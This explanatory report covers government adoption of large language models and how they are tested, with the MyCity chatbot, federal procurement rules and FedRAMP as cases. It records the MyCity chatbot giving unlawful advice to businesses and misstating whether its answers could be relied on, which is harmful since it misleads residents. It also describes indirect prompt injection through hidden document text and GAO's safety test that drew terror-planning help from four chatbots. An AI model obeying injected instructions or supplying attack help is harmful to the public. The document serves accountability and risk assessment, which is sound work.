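# Government adoption of generative AI and the independent testing of large language models

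## What governments are adopting and what independent testing means

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, sound or code on request. Public bodies have taken it up quickly since 2023. Ministries give it to civil servants for drafting and research, armed forces are adopting it, and city governments put it on their websites to answer residents' questions. Most of these products run on large language models (LLMs), which can make errors that are hard to foresee, and governments use them in work that affects people's money, rights and safety. Testing has therefore grown alongside adoption. State institutes do some of it, including the US federal testing centre CAISSI (called CAISI until 2026) and the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI). Accredited assessors, private firms, non-profits and occasionally journalists do the rest.

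A model's developer is the company that builds it. Its deployer is the body that puts it to use, which in government is usually a public agency. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time.

### How an LLM works and where public bodies use one

An LLM is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that produces text, code or actions in reply to written instructions, or "prompts". Programmers write the rules of ordinary software by hand. Chandrasekaran, Mayer and Frase (2025) explain in *Test and Evaluation of Large Language Models to Support Informed Government Acquisition* that an LLM's rules come from its training data instead. People cannot easily read these rules. The program builds a reply piece by piece, choosing each piece partly by chance from continuations that its training makes probable, so the same question can produce different answers. This complicates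 testing, because software testers usually supply a fixed input and check for the one correct output. Chandrasekaran and colleagues doubt that this method is enough for an LLM.

Public bodies use LLMs in three main forms, and New York City has had examples of each. The simplest is a general chat assistant for staff. In 2025, at least one city agency and four mayoral offices used OpenAI's ChatGPT to draft emails, think up interview questions and suggest social media posts, according to City & State's *Mamdani's government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026).

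An agency can also build a model into its own systems to perform one step of a longer process. New York's 311 app, which residents use to request city services, lets them upload a photo, and Microsoft's AI products match it to the right kind of request. Chandrasekaran and colleagues describe a more elaborate case, a department that analyses written records of financial transactions. The LLM picks out the names and the links between them, and separate software works out which names refer to the same entity and draws the network.

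Finally, a model can answer the public's questions directly. New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in 2023 to explain city rules to business owners.

Whether and when an official can catch an error depends on how the government uses the model. An employee who asks for a draft email can correct it before sending it. When the model is part of a larger system, an error may pass through several more steps before anyone checks. A resident who asks a public chatbot about the law gets the answer without an official reviewing it first.

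The total amount of AI in city government is harder to measure. New York agencies must report each year on tools that use machine learning or predictive analytics in decisions affecting the public. They listed 86 tools at 19 agencies for 2025, up from 31 tools at 11 agencies in 2022, according to Vital City's *AI and the City* (2026). Those figures include older statistical tools as well as LLMs, so they show a general trend rather than the spread of LLMs.

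### The main risks

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. Five problems matter most for the uses just described.

The most familiar problem is false statements. An LLM can produce false text in the same confident tone as true text because it generates probable continuations, which are not always true. NIST calls this confabulation. If a hospital's model summarizes a patient's records and adds a condition the patient never had, a doctor may prescribe the wrong treatment. The model may also invent reasoning or citations to support the false statement, which makes the mistake harder to catch.

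Language models sometimes reproduce personal details from their training data, even details that appeared in only a few documents. Staff can also leak data through their prompts. A caseworker who pastes a claimant's medical letter into a commercial chatbot may be giving it to the developer. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported in October 2024 that developers may collect users' prompts, and that some use them to improve their products unless the user opts out.

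A government service can be biased without producing offensive output. If it works well in standard English but poorly in other languages or dialects, it serves some residents worse than others. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation's MyCity System* (2025) describes a small example. Auditors typed "any summer camp park program for kid 5 year old" into the MyCity chatbot and got nothing useful. When they changed the ending to "5 year old kid", they got a detailed answer. The auditors noted that this may disadvantage people who have learning disabilities or speak English as a second language.

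Documents can contain hidden instructions for an LLM, which receives its instructions and the documents it processes as one stream of text and does not reliably distinguish between them. Suppose an agency uses an LLM to summarise grant applications, and an applicant adds a line in white type on a white page telling the model to rate the application as outstanding. The official can't see the line, but the model may follow it. Security specialists call this indirect prompt injection. NIST notes that researchers have already used it to steal proprietary data and to run malicious code on someone else's machine.

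Misuse is a problem caused by the user. A chatbot will probably refuse to tell someone how to build a bomb, but GAO explains that the same person may get further by asking for a story about how a bomb is built. An agency that puts a general-purpose model on its website lets anyone try this.

Human review helps with all of these, but less than one might hope. NIST warns of "automation bias", or excessive deference to automated systems, and expects people to depend on the technology more as it becomes more reliable. An employee who has read two hundred good summaries may not read the next one closely.

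### Three things a tester can assess

When an agency announces that an AI system has passed its tests, the meaning of that result depends on what the testers examined. They may have assessed the model alone, meaning the LLM as the developer supplies it to many customers. They may have assessed the finished product, which adds the documents the model draws on, its standing instructions, its filters and the screen that users see. Or they may have assessed one particular use of the product, taking into account the job it does, the people it does it for and the consequences if it goes wrong. NIST similarly distinguishes risks at the level of a model or system from risks in a specific use, and notes that the remedies may differ.

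An evaluation is a structured test of what a model or product does, scored against a stated measure. Developers mostly report how their models score on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions on mathematics, coding or general reasoning. In red teaming, people or programs try to make a model or product fail or cause harm. An impact assessment is a document in which the deployer sets out the purpose, risks and safeguards of one particular use of a system. Assurance covers all the activities that give others grounds to trust a claim about a system, including testing, audit, certification and review.

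A system that passes a test at one level may still fail at another. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018) explains that a standard covering only a coffee pot's cord cannot show that the pot is electrically safe, because the heating element could still be dangerous. Similarly, high benchmark scores for the model underlying MyCity would not have shown whether the chatbot, working from the city's web pages, could state the law on tips correctly. Good results for the chatbot itself would not have shown that it was suitable for every use. A chatbot that is right 95 times in 100 may be acceptable for finding an office's opening hours but not for telling a landlord which tenants he may turn away.

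An agency can safely use a mediocre model for first drafts of social media posts, since somebody reads the drafts and little depends on them. The agency learns almost nothing from this about whether the model is fit to help decide benefit claims.

Benchmarks have weaknesses even as tests of models. GAO reports that test questions can end up in a model's training data, in which case a high score may partly reflect memorization. NIST adds that passing an exam designed for humans, such as a professional licensing test, does not guarantee that a model will work reliably in that profession. Results also become outdated as products change. New York's technology office kept updating the data behind MyCity, so a test in spring covered a somewhat different product from the one residents were using in autumn.

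### What a clean test result shows

Even a well-chosen test of the right system can prove less than it seems to. If an agency puts 300 questions to a chatbot and finds no failures, the true failure rate could still be above zero.

Let p be the share of all answers that are failures. The chance that any one answer is acceptable is 1 − p, and the chance that n independent answers are all acceptable is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians commonly look for the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

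(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is roughly −p, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is roughly 3/n. For 300 tests with no failures, the bound is 1%. The true rate may be far lower, even zero, but the tests cannot rule out 1%. At 100,000 answers a day, a 1% failure rate would mean about 1,000 failures.

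| Tests with no failure | 95% upper bound on failure rate | Failures a day at that rate, with 100,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

To show that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, an agency needs about 30,000 tests with no failures. A single failure in 300 tests raises the upper bound on the rate from 1% to about 1.6%. Somebody also has to mark the answers, and if an expert in city law needs two minutes for each one, marking 30,000 takes 1,000 hours.

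All of this assumes that the test questions are a random sample of what people will actually ask, that the marker notices every failure, and that the system stays the same after the test. The first assumption is probably the weakest. Officials tend to write test questions in tidy sentences, while residents type whatever comes to mind, and the summer camp example shows how much a small change in wording can matter. NIST also warns that results from laboratory conditions may not carry over to real use.

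The 3/n rule also does not apply to attackers, who look for the inputs most likely to cause a failure. Red teams, which imitate attackers, can show that a dangerous failure exists, but their results do not give a failure rate for ordinary users because they pick their inputs on purpose.

### Who does the testing

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary that two international standards organisations publish jointly, classifies testing by the tester's relationship to what is being tested. First-party testing is testing by the organisation that provides the object, such as a developer checking its own model. Second-party testing is testing by someone with a user's interest in the object, such as an agency that is thinking of buying it. Third-party testing is testing by someone who is independent of the provider and has no user interest in the object.

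These categories are stricter than their everyday meanings. If a developer hires a consultant and controls the work, ISO/IEC still counts the result as first-party. An outside firm that audits a supplier is doing second-party work if the purchaser controls the audit. ISO/IEC also lists central government purchasing bodies and some regulators as examples of second parties, because they represent users' interests. A government that tests a model before buying it is therefore not a third party, however independent it is of the developer. The category of a state testing institute is debatable, because the government that runs it is often also a customer.

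Carnahan and Phelps explain that testing produces information about whether a product meets requirements, and that a formal statement that it does is a separate step. According to StandardsPortal, a reference site on standards, certification is a third party's written assurance that a product, process, service or person meets specified requirements. In accreditation, an authoritative body formally recognises that testers and certifiers are competent.

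ISO/IEC defines independence as freedom from another's control or authority, and treats impartiality, or objectivity about the outcome, as separate. The distinction is useful because a firm that no developer controls may still hope to win a developer's next contract. Readers can learn more about a tester's position from four questions than from the word "independent".

The developer, the deploying agency, the taxpayer or a donor may pay for the test, and whoever pays usually has a say in how much the tester examines.

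Chandrasekaran and colleagues distinguish three situations, which differ in how much of a model an agency can see and how often it can test it. An agency that develops a model in-house can inspect everything and test continuously. One that adapts somebody else's model sees only its own adaptation data and can test at intervals. One that buys a finished product may get a single acceptance test. For example, an agency might buy small drones to search disaster sites, with an LLM inside that turns operators' messages into commands. The agency knows nothing about the model and can only try out the drones before placing a large order.

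A tester's independence depends partly on who decides whether its reports are published and who can replace it. If the client owns the reports, the public may see only the favorable ones. A client who can choose a more lenient competitor next year has some influence over this year's findings, even if neither side ever mentions it.

### The MyCity chatbot

New York's chatbot is a useful case because the city office that ran it, journalists, and the city comptroller's auditors all tested it.

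The City of New York (2023) announced the chatbot in October 2023 as a pilot that would give business owners trusted information from more than 2,000 city web pages, though the auditors date the launch to September. It ran on Microsoft's AI service. In March 2024 the city's small business commissioner, Kevin Kim, told a panel that government could not risk losing the public's trust "even one time".

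Later that month two newsrooms, The Markup and THE CITY, published the results of asking the chatbot ordinary questions. It answered that employers can take workers' tips, businesses can refuse cash, and landlords can turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence It's Encouraging Illegal Behavior* (2024) explains that all three are illegal in New York, except that landlords can reject vouchers in rare circumstances.

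Mayor Eric Adams promised to fix the problems but left the chatbot online. *New York City's AI chatbot has been telling businesses to break the law*, an Associated Press report (Offenhartz, 2024), brought wider coverage to his decision. The city labelled the chatbot a beta product and told visitors not to treat its responses as legal or professional advice. When reporters then asked the chatbot whether they could use it for professional business advice, its reply was yes. In March 2025, the city extended it from business questions to government services in general.

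The city's Office of Technology and Innovation told the auditors that the chatbot was more than 95% accurate. The New York City Comptroller's team found that the office had divided by the number of responses it had recorded rather than the number of questions users had asked. Measured against questions asked, accuracy in August 2025 ranged from 84.8% to 92.7%. Users asked more than 2,200 questions that July and August, so at those rates the chatbot would have failed to answer about 160 to 330 of them accurately.

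The two sides also disagreed about user ratings. Seventy people had rated an answer, 50 of them negatively, and the auditors reported this as 71% dissatisfaction. The technology office preferred a figure of about 2.25% of all responses, which is roughly those same 50 negative ratings divided by the total number of questions. Neither number is a good estimate of the error rate. The office's figure counts everyone who left no rating as satisfied, while the auditors' figure may be skewed because annoyed users may well be more likely to rate a chatbot.

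The four questions help explain what each outside group could find out. The journalists did not need the city's money or, because the chatbot was open to the public, its permission. They decided what to publish, and the city could not replace them. But they had only the access that any visitor had, and they chose their own questions, so they could prove that the chatbot gave unlawful advice but not how often. The auditors saw internal reports and user data, but they relied on the technology office to provide them. When they recommended red teaming, the office replied that it already did this and supplied a one-page summary of a test from 2023. The summary had too little detail for the auditors to tell whether anyone had tested for inaccurate or inconsistent answers.

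Neither group could switch the chatbot off, so the decision fell to the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani. In January 2026, while discussing a $12 billion budget gap, he called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and named it as a possible saving. He said it had cost around half a million dollars. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that a member of his transition team had seen the newsrooms' reporting and brought it to him. The chatbot was offline by 4 February, 22 months after the first tests were published.

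New York has since tried to set up a permanent office to check the tools its agencies use. A law that the City Council passed in 2025 requires an Office of Algorithmic Accountability to analyse these tools, evaluate their risks and set up a process for public complaints. The city was due to open the office by June 2026 and budgeted $1.4 million for six employees, but in July City & State found no sign that it existed. At the end of August the state comptroller reported that the city had only partially carried out recommendations from 2023 on how government should use AI (McDonough, 2026, *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance*).

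## United States civilian agencies: buying LLMs and assessing their risk

US federal agencies can buy general-purpose AI assistants ready-made through the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, which cut the price to almost nothing in 2025. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) requires civilian agencies to assess their riskier uses of AI. Since October 2026, a GSA contract clause has also set out what companies selling LLMs must disclose and what the government may test for itself.

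### From $1 deals to metered prices

Through its OneGov programme, GSA negotiates with each supplier once for the whole government. In August 2025 GSA (2025) announced that agencies could buy ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for large organisations, for $1 per agency. Six days later GSA (2025) announced that Anthropic would offer its Claude models to all three branches of government, also for $1. Google, xAI and the search company Perplexity offered their products for less than 50 cents per agency.

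By May 2026 agencies had placed more than 120 orders for these AI products, making them available to about 3.4 million people, according to FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026). Not all of those people necessarily used them. OpenAI put its own users at a little over 1 million, including those in state and local government.

Jessica Tillipman, who studies procurement law at George Washington University, warned that the real costs would come later. Employees build up projects and habits around one assistant and do not want to switch, so the agency has less bargaining power when the promotional price ends. She noted that federal purchasing rules already include a warning against below-cost entry prices for this reason. Laura Stanton, who runs GSA's purchasing arm, argued that agencies lose leverage when they buy separately and regain it under a single agreement. Both may be right,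 since a large buyer can get good terms at the start and still find it hard to leave. An agency that cannot easily drop a product is also in a weak position to demand more testing evidence about it.

The ChatGPT and Claude deals were due to end on 30 September 2026. GSA replaced the first with a 27-month agreement that takes 50% off the price of tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write and that developers bill for. Anthropic extended its $1 offer by a month and then agreed to a 40% discount, despite a continuing legal battle with the Pentagon, according to Wilkinson's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (2026). The other companies kept their promotional prices for longer. The table gives the terms in GSA's *Buy SI*, a price list that GSA updated on 25 November 2026. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", which federal documents have used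 in place of "artificial intelligence" since that autumn.)

| Product | Promotional price | Terms in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | $1 per agency | 50% off tokens until December 2028 |
| Claude (Anthropic) | $1 | 40% off tokens until January 2029 |
| Gemini (Google) | $0.47 per agency | Same price until February 2027 |
| Grok (xAI) | $0.42 per agency | Same price until March 2027 |
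| Perplexity | $0.25 per agency | Same price until March 2027 |

Under metered pricing, unlike flat pricing, each extra question adds to an agency's bill. Wilkinson cites a warning from the analyst firm Gartner that agencies will struggle to predict the total because vendors reveal little about how they count tokens. A few heavy users can account for much of the spending. Testing uses tokens too, so an agency that wants to put 30,000 test questions to a chatbot now has to pay for the answers, although this will probably cost much less than having experts mark them.

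GSA credits its AI agreements with about $1.4 billion in savings. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how much AI the agencies would have bought at full price.

### A shared platform for trying models

Agencies that want to compare models before choosing one can use USAi, a platform with tools for chat, coding and summarising documents. GSA launched it in August 2025 as a free "evaluation suite" for agencies. MeriTalk (2026), a news outlet on government technology, reported that more than 25 agencies were using the platform by June 2026 and that GSA planned to add 60 more by the end of the year.

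USAi stopped being free at the start of September 2026. Dille (2026) reported that agencies now pay a platform fee plus the cost of the models they use. According to Nextgov's *GSA to require agencies to pay for USAi* (2026), the platform had until then relied on funding from Congress, and GSA said that fees would let it keep improving the service without depending only on that funding.

*What do agencies get now that USAi isn't free?* (Bracken, 2026) reports that GSA handles purchasing and testing for agencies that pay for USAi, so their own teams can start at once. GSA also spares those teams months of work on an authority to operate, the formal decision that a system is secure enough to run on a government network. Ryan Palmer, who leads AI architecture at GSA, calls all this the "boring work". GSA is developing better evaluation methods for USAi with CAISI. Cloud products sold through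 GSA must also hold or be seeking authorisation under FedRAMP, a separate security scheme in which vendors pay accredited assessors.

Testing a model once for all agencies makes more sense than testing it 60 times, but each agency still has to test its own uses. The Agriculture Department, for example, would have to test whether a model can answer farmers' questions about crop insurance.

The fees also put GSA in a slightly awkward position, because it tests the models and now needs other agencies to pay for a platform that offers them. This doesn't necessarily distort the tests, but it is a reason to publish the results.

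### How many uses agencies report

Federal agencies other than the Defense Department and the intelligence services must publish yearly inventories of their AI uses. The 2025 inventories list 3,611 uses, of which 1,818 had reached at least the pilot stage, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026).

Reports differ on how fast the total grew because they use different starting points. Global Government Forum gives a rise of 105%, from 1,757 uses in 2024. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* gives a smaller increase, which fits a higher starting count. Quartz's *ChatGPT and Claude are entering the U.S. government. Should we be concerned?* put the inventory at 2,133 uses in January 2025, and the total of 3,611 is 69% more than that.

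Some of the growth reflects better reporting. NASA's reported uses rose from 18 to 425, mainly because it began to include research projects it had previously left out. Even without NASA, agencies added about 1,000 uses.

The inventories are a poor guide to LLM use because they cover all kinds of AI and miss much of the most common use of LLMs. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) does not require agencies to list ordinary off-the-shelf products individually unless the use is high-impact. Agencies only have to certify that they have such products. A chat assistant available to everyone in a department may therefore have no entry.

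Other figures suggest that such assistants are now normal. Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, said that more than three quarters of the largest agencies had given at least one major chatbot to 10,000 or more employees in 2025, FedScoop reported. Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) puts the number of federal, state and local organisations using Claude at about 500, and estimates that use in federal civilian agencies grew about 20-fold in a year. Use is clearly growing, but Anthropic has an interest in reporting growth, and the 20-fold estimate is hard to interpret without the starting number.

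### Deciding which uses are high-impact

OMB's main rules on risk are in memorandum M-25-21, from April 2025. The stricter requirements apply only to "high-impact" uses, in which the AI's output is the "principal basis" for a decision or action that significantly affects people's rights or safety. The memorandum requires little for uses such as editing emails with a chatbot.

Suppose a benefits agency wants an LLM to read claimants' medical records and recommend who qualifies for disability payments. If examiners normally adopt the recommendation, the use is high-impact. If the LLM only summarises the records and an examiner decides, the agency can argue that the summary is not the principal basis for the decision. But if the summary leaves out a diagnosis, an examiner who relies on it may reject a claimant who qualifies.

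The Biden administration's test was broader and also covered AI that significantly influenced an outcome. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on those earlier rules, told FedScoop that it can be very hard to tell whether AI is the principal basis for a decision, because agencies often use it to inform a person. She thinks it would be easier to ask whether AI plays any part in the decision. She also worries that the current wording gives a loophole to officials who don't want their system covered.

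Agencies applying the new test listed 445 high-impact uses in their 2025 inventories, or 12.3% of the total, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). In 2024 they had placed 351 uses, or 16.5%, in the older categories. Brookings could match more than 1,000 uses across the two years. Of those that had carried the older label, 175 kept an equivalent one and 32 lost it, including nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department. Agencies justified more than half of the downgrades by saying that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision.

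So most risky uses remained covered by the rules when the definition changed. OMB presumes that certain kinds of use are high-impact, but an agency that disagrees can record that a particular use is not. Agencies did this 110 times in the 2025 inventories, which may be more worrying than the change in definition. FedScoop found that analysts were unsure how the agencies had reached those decisions.

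In August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) told agencies that AI which supports the evaluation of job applicants probably falls outside the high-impact category, according to Alder's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). Whether that is reasonable depends on what "supports" means in practice. If a recruiter receives 800 applications, has an LLM rank them, and reads only the top 40, a person still chooses the successful candidate, but the ranking effectively decides the outcome for the other 760 applicants.

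Agencies can also get the classification wrong simply because they are disorganised. In September 2026 the inspector general of the Small Business Administration found that the agency needed a better way to classify high-impact uses, a board to govern AI and a strategy for generative AI (Bracken, 2026, *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*).

### Testing and review before launch

Once an agency has classed a use as high-impact, M-25-21 requires it to test the system before using it, under conditions that reflect how staff will use it. The benefits agency might run the LLM on several hundred old claims and compare its recommendations with the correct decisions. An agency that cannot inspect a product it has bought can put questions to it and study the answers, or it can give the vendor test data and ask for the results, which means trusting the vendor to run the test properly.

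The agency must also write an impact assessment that sets out the system's purpose and expected benefits, the quality of the data, the possible effects on the public, the costs, and a schedule for reassessment. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and an official formally accepts the remaining risk.

After launch, the agency must monitor the system for harm and falling performance, train the people who operate it, and give the public a way to appeal decisions. The agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement for a particular system, but must explain in writing why meeting it would increase the overall risk or seriously obstruct important work. The agency reports these waivers to OMB.

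The list is sensible, and the internal reviewer is a useful addition, but this is still second-party testing. The agency pays for the work, decides how thorough it should be and chooses the reviewer. If senior officials have promised that the system will be running by spring, the reviewer presumably knows this and may feel pressure to approve it.

Agencies had until April 2026 to bring existing high-impact uses into compliance or end them. Brookings found that more than 85% of the high-impact uses already operating lacked some required information about how the agency was managing the risk. That figure comes from inventories that agencies began publishing in January, so some agencies may have complied later. A missing entry also does not prove that the agency failed to run a test.

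FedScoop reported that several agencies changed their inventories around the time of the deadline, adding detail and in some cases removing the high-impact label. Removing the label is legitimate if the original classification was wrong, but it also means the requirements no longer apply, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether an agency was correcting an error or avoiding the requirements. It is therefore uncertain how many agencies met the deadline.

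The Department of Veterans Affairs has more high-impact AI uses than all other agencies combined. Friedler pointed out that its 2025 inventory includes less than its 2024 inventory did about how it protects veterans from inappropriate uses. She said the department may be taking the same care as before without publishing it, but the change gave her much less confidence.

### The contract clause

An agency that buys an LLM can test only what the vendor lets it access, so the contract terms matter. OMB's second memorandum, M-25-22, issued in April 2025, addresses how agencies buy AI. It covers the protection of government data, the risk of vendor lock-in, and a preference for American products. A third, M-26-04, followed in December 2025 and deals specifically with LLMs. It gives guidance on carrying out President Trump's order that agencies buy only models that follow "unbiased AI principles".

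GSA's clause 552.239-7001 makes much of this binding on vendors. The clause went through three versions. *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (GSA, 2026), the March draft, covered all kinds of AI and banned foreign systems outright. It also barred vendors from using their own policies as grounds for a system to refuse a government request.

In June GSA narrowed the clause to LLMs that process government data. The revised draft also protected trade secrets and capped what a vendor might owe if an agency had to remove its product (Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026). But it imposed duties on the whole supply chain, including developers and service providers who might have no contract with the government (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, 2026).

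Many of the objections in the more than 75 comments that GSA received were about the supply-chain duties. Companies often build products on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Nvidia argued that the rule would shut these models out of government, because their publishers may never see any government data and could not carry out the duties. Palantir, which offers other companies' models on its own platform, objected that GSA would hold it responsible for models it does not control. Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the rule. The contractors' association PSC (2026) welcomed several of the June changes but still considered the duties unworkable for open-weight developers.

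GSA published the final wording at the end of September 2026 and made it mandatory in new contracts from 19 October. Formal rulemaking, with another round of public comment, will follow. The table shows how the main terms changed.

| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products covered | All AI | LLMs that process government data | LLM products the government buys, if they handle its data |
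| Suppliers covered | Anyone who provides, operates or licenses the AI | Developers, operators, integrators and service providers | Subcontractors that handle government data |
| Government's right to suspend use | Until the vendor fixes the problem | Until the vendor fixes the problem | At any time |

The final clause covers chatbots, agents, and office software in which an LLM is an important feature. It does not apply when a contractor uses an LLM only on its own internal systems, according to Wiley Rein's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). For example, it does not cover a consultancy that uses ChatGPT only to draft its own emails.

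Most of the clause concerns data, but several terms cover testing. GSA's March draft has the fullest list of documents that an agency could request, including an explanation of how the system reaches its outputs, known biases and limitations, performance figures, the vendor's methods of testing for bias, and whatever else the agency needs for its impact assessment under M-25-21. The draft covered existing commercial documents, so a vendor would mostly hand over tests that it had designed and paid for itself. Under the final clause, vendors must still provide documents and testing methods on bias when an agency requests them.

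Will (2026) explains in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that vendors must also tell the government within seven days about a change that makes the product noticeably more biased, less safe or less accurate. This is better than learning about such changes from users. But the vendor decides whether a change is large enough to report, and employees may use the altered product for several days before the agency hears about it.

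Finally, the government may run its own automated tests. GSA's March draft allowed it to do this at any time, with its own questions, on the product as configured for government users, and required the vendor to provide the technical means. An agency would learn more from such tests than from the underlying model's benchmark scores. The final clause keeps the right to run automated tests but does not require anyone to use it, and an agency gains little from that right if it has no one to write the questions or study the results.

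### The dispute over "ideological content"

The government may use these tests to look for bias, untruthfulness, safety problems and "unsolicited ideological content", a phrase left over from a longer argument about politics.

Trump's July 2025 order is titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". GSA's March draft turned it into two principles. An LLM would have to be truthful when users asked for facts, and be a neutral tool that did not favour "ideological dogmas such as Diversity, Equity, Inclusion". If a vendor failed to comply and the agency ended the contract, the vendor would have to pay the reasonable costs of removing its product.

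The underlying idea is reasonable, since a taxpayer who asks an official chatbot about a filing deadline should not also get a political opinion, whichever party is in power. Critics do not object to testing for bias. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called bias a significant problem and said she wants the government to check for it. She is troubled by the other phrase, which could mean very different things to different people. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) reported her fear that officials could declare some content "ideological" and then refuse to work with the company behind it.

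The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an industry group, told GSA that contractors can take responsibility only for what they control, and that many cannot guarantee the neutrality of a model someone else built.

GSA gave way on much of this. Vendors must now make "reasonable efforts" to have their LLMs prioritize accuracy and objectivity and indicate uncertainty. GSA removed the ban on partisan judgments and the list of principles, although vendors may still have to supply documents about those principles. Tillipman responded "Hallelujah" and took the changes as a sign that the original requirement had been unworkable, both technically and as a contract term. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, agreed that the final clause would do much less harm, but thought an official could still use it to pressure a vendor. The Alliance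 for Digital Innovation, a technology industry group, saw many improvements but still expected some terms to deter companies.

The critics are right about the remaining phrase, mainly because it is so hard to measure. A tester can easily check whether a chatbot gives the correct filing deadline, but it is much harder to score an answer on the history of the minimum wage that mentions racial differences in pay. One marker might count the mention as relevant history and another as unsolicited ideology, so the score would depend heavily on who did the marking.

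Secrecy could make this worse. The March draft did not require the government to show vendors its test questions or methods. Secrecy keeps the questions out of training data, but vendors cannot easily challenge the result of a test they cannot see, and the government may now suspend a product whenever it likes. GSA will need to publish at least a definition and some examples if its tests of ideological content are to be credible.

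### Fewer people to check the output

Many of these safeguards depend on somebody reading what the AI produces. In October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the Agriculture Department, told a conference that keeping a human in the loop had become "untenable" because staff and contract cuts had left too few people to do it. He said AI tools would have to do the work and report back (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*).

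Rojas would give AI agents as few permissions as possible and let them run without a person only where an agency had a strong risk framework, had analysed its networks and kept monitoring them. He seems to have had IT and security work in mind, not decisions about farmers' loans. An official from Customs and Border Protection at the same event wanted humans to stay in the loop.

Even so, the remark points to a weakness in the OMB rules. Agencies have kept uses out of the high-impact category by arguing that AI is not the principal basis for the decision, often presumably because an employee makes it. If an agency later loses half of those employees and the rest approve whatever the LLM suggests, the argument no longer holds. The software has not changed, so a vendor's notice of changes would not reveal the problem. The agency would have to notice it and reclassify the use itself while short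 of staff.

### GAO's test of four chatbots

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) usually reviews how agencies spend money and run programmes, but in spring 2026 it secretly tested commercial versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, the four main assistants in the OneGov deals. It published the results in November. All four provided information that could help someone carry out a terrorist attack, and experts GAO consulted judged the information viable, according to Alder's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026).

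The companies replied that their products had improved since the spring, and that no technology can prevent every misuse. Anthropic also objected to how GAO had compared the models. One company reviewed more than 300 of GAO's prompts and found that about a third had led to refusals, a third to harmless answers and a third to redirections towards something less harmful. Kevin Walsh of GAO accepted that this showed the safeguards at work, but pointed out that his team had still got the dangerous information.

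GAO ran only one test on each of the four models and did not disclose which model received which scenario. The results therefore show that the safeguards in all four could fail, but not which product is safest. They also provide little evidence about whether a caseworker should trust a model's summary of a medical file, because a model that refuses to help with explosives can still misstate a diagnosis.

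Unlike everyone else who tests LLMs for civilian agencies, GAO was not choosing a product, selling one or running a platform. Senator Maggie Hassan requested the study, and Congress funds GAO's work. The developers did not know about the tests while GAO was running them. GAO printed their comments in its report, but they had no control over its findings.

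## FedRAMP: accredited assessors paid by the vendor

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) checks the security of cloud services that US agencies want to use. A cloud service runs on the vendor's computers and reaches users over the internet, so most commercial chatbots count as one. OMB created the programme in 2011 to stop agencies from repeating one another's security reviews. GSA now runs it, and Congress wrote it into law in December 2022. FedRAMP has long relied on private firms to assess products at the vendor's expense.

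### How a cloud service gets approved

GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024) describes the traditional route, which starts when a vendor finds an agency willing to sponsor its application. The vendor writes a plan describing its security controls, such as encryption, login rules and records of who opened which file, and hires an accredited assessor, long known as a third-party assessment organisation (3PAO). The assessor plans the tests with the agency's input, carries them out and writes a report. The vendor then draws up a schedule for fixing the weaknesses.

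The sponsoring government agency reviews the documents and, if it accepts the remaining risk, gives the service an authority to operate. FedRAMP's staff review the assessor's plan and report before listing the service as authorised. Other agencies can reuse this work, though each decides for itself whether to use the service.

The level of approval depends on how much harm a security failure could do. In April 2023, about three quarters of the authorisations that large agencies relied on were at the moderate level, where a failure could cause serious damage. In 2026 FedRAMP replaced its low, moderate and high levels with Classes B, C and D, and added a Class A for vendors working towards a higher class, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026). It also began calling its own approval a "certification", to avoid confusion with an agency's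 authority to operate.

### Who accredits the assessors

According to MeriTalk, the American Association for Laboratory Accreditation (A2LA) has accredited FedRAMP's assessors since the programme hired it in 2013. A2LA applies ISO/IEC 17020, an international standard for organisations that carry out inspections, plus some requirements specific to FedRAMP. A new firm can expect to spend at least a year in A2LA's programme before FedRAMP will consider recognising it.

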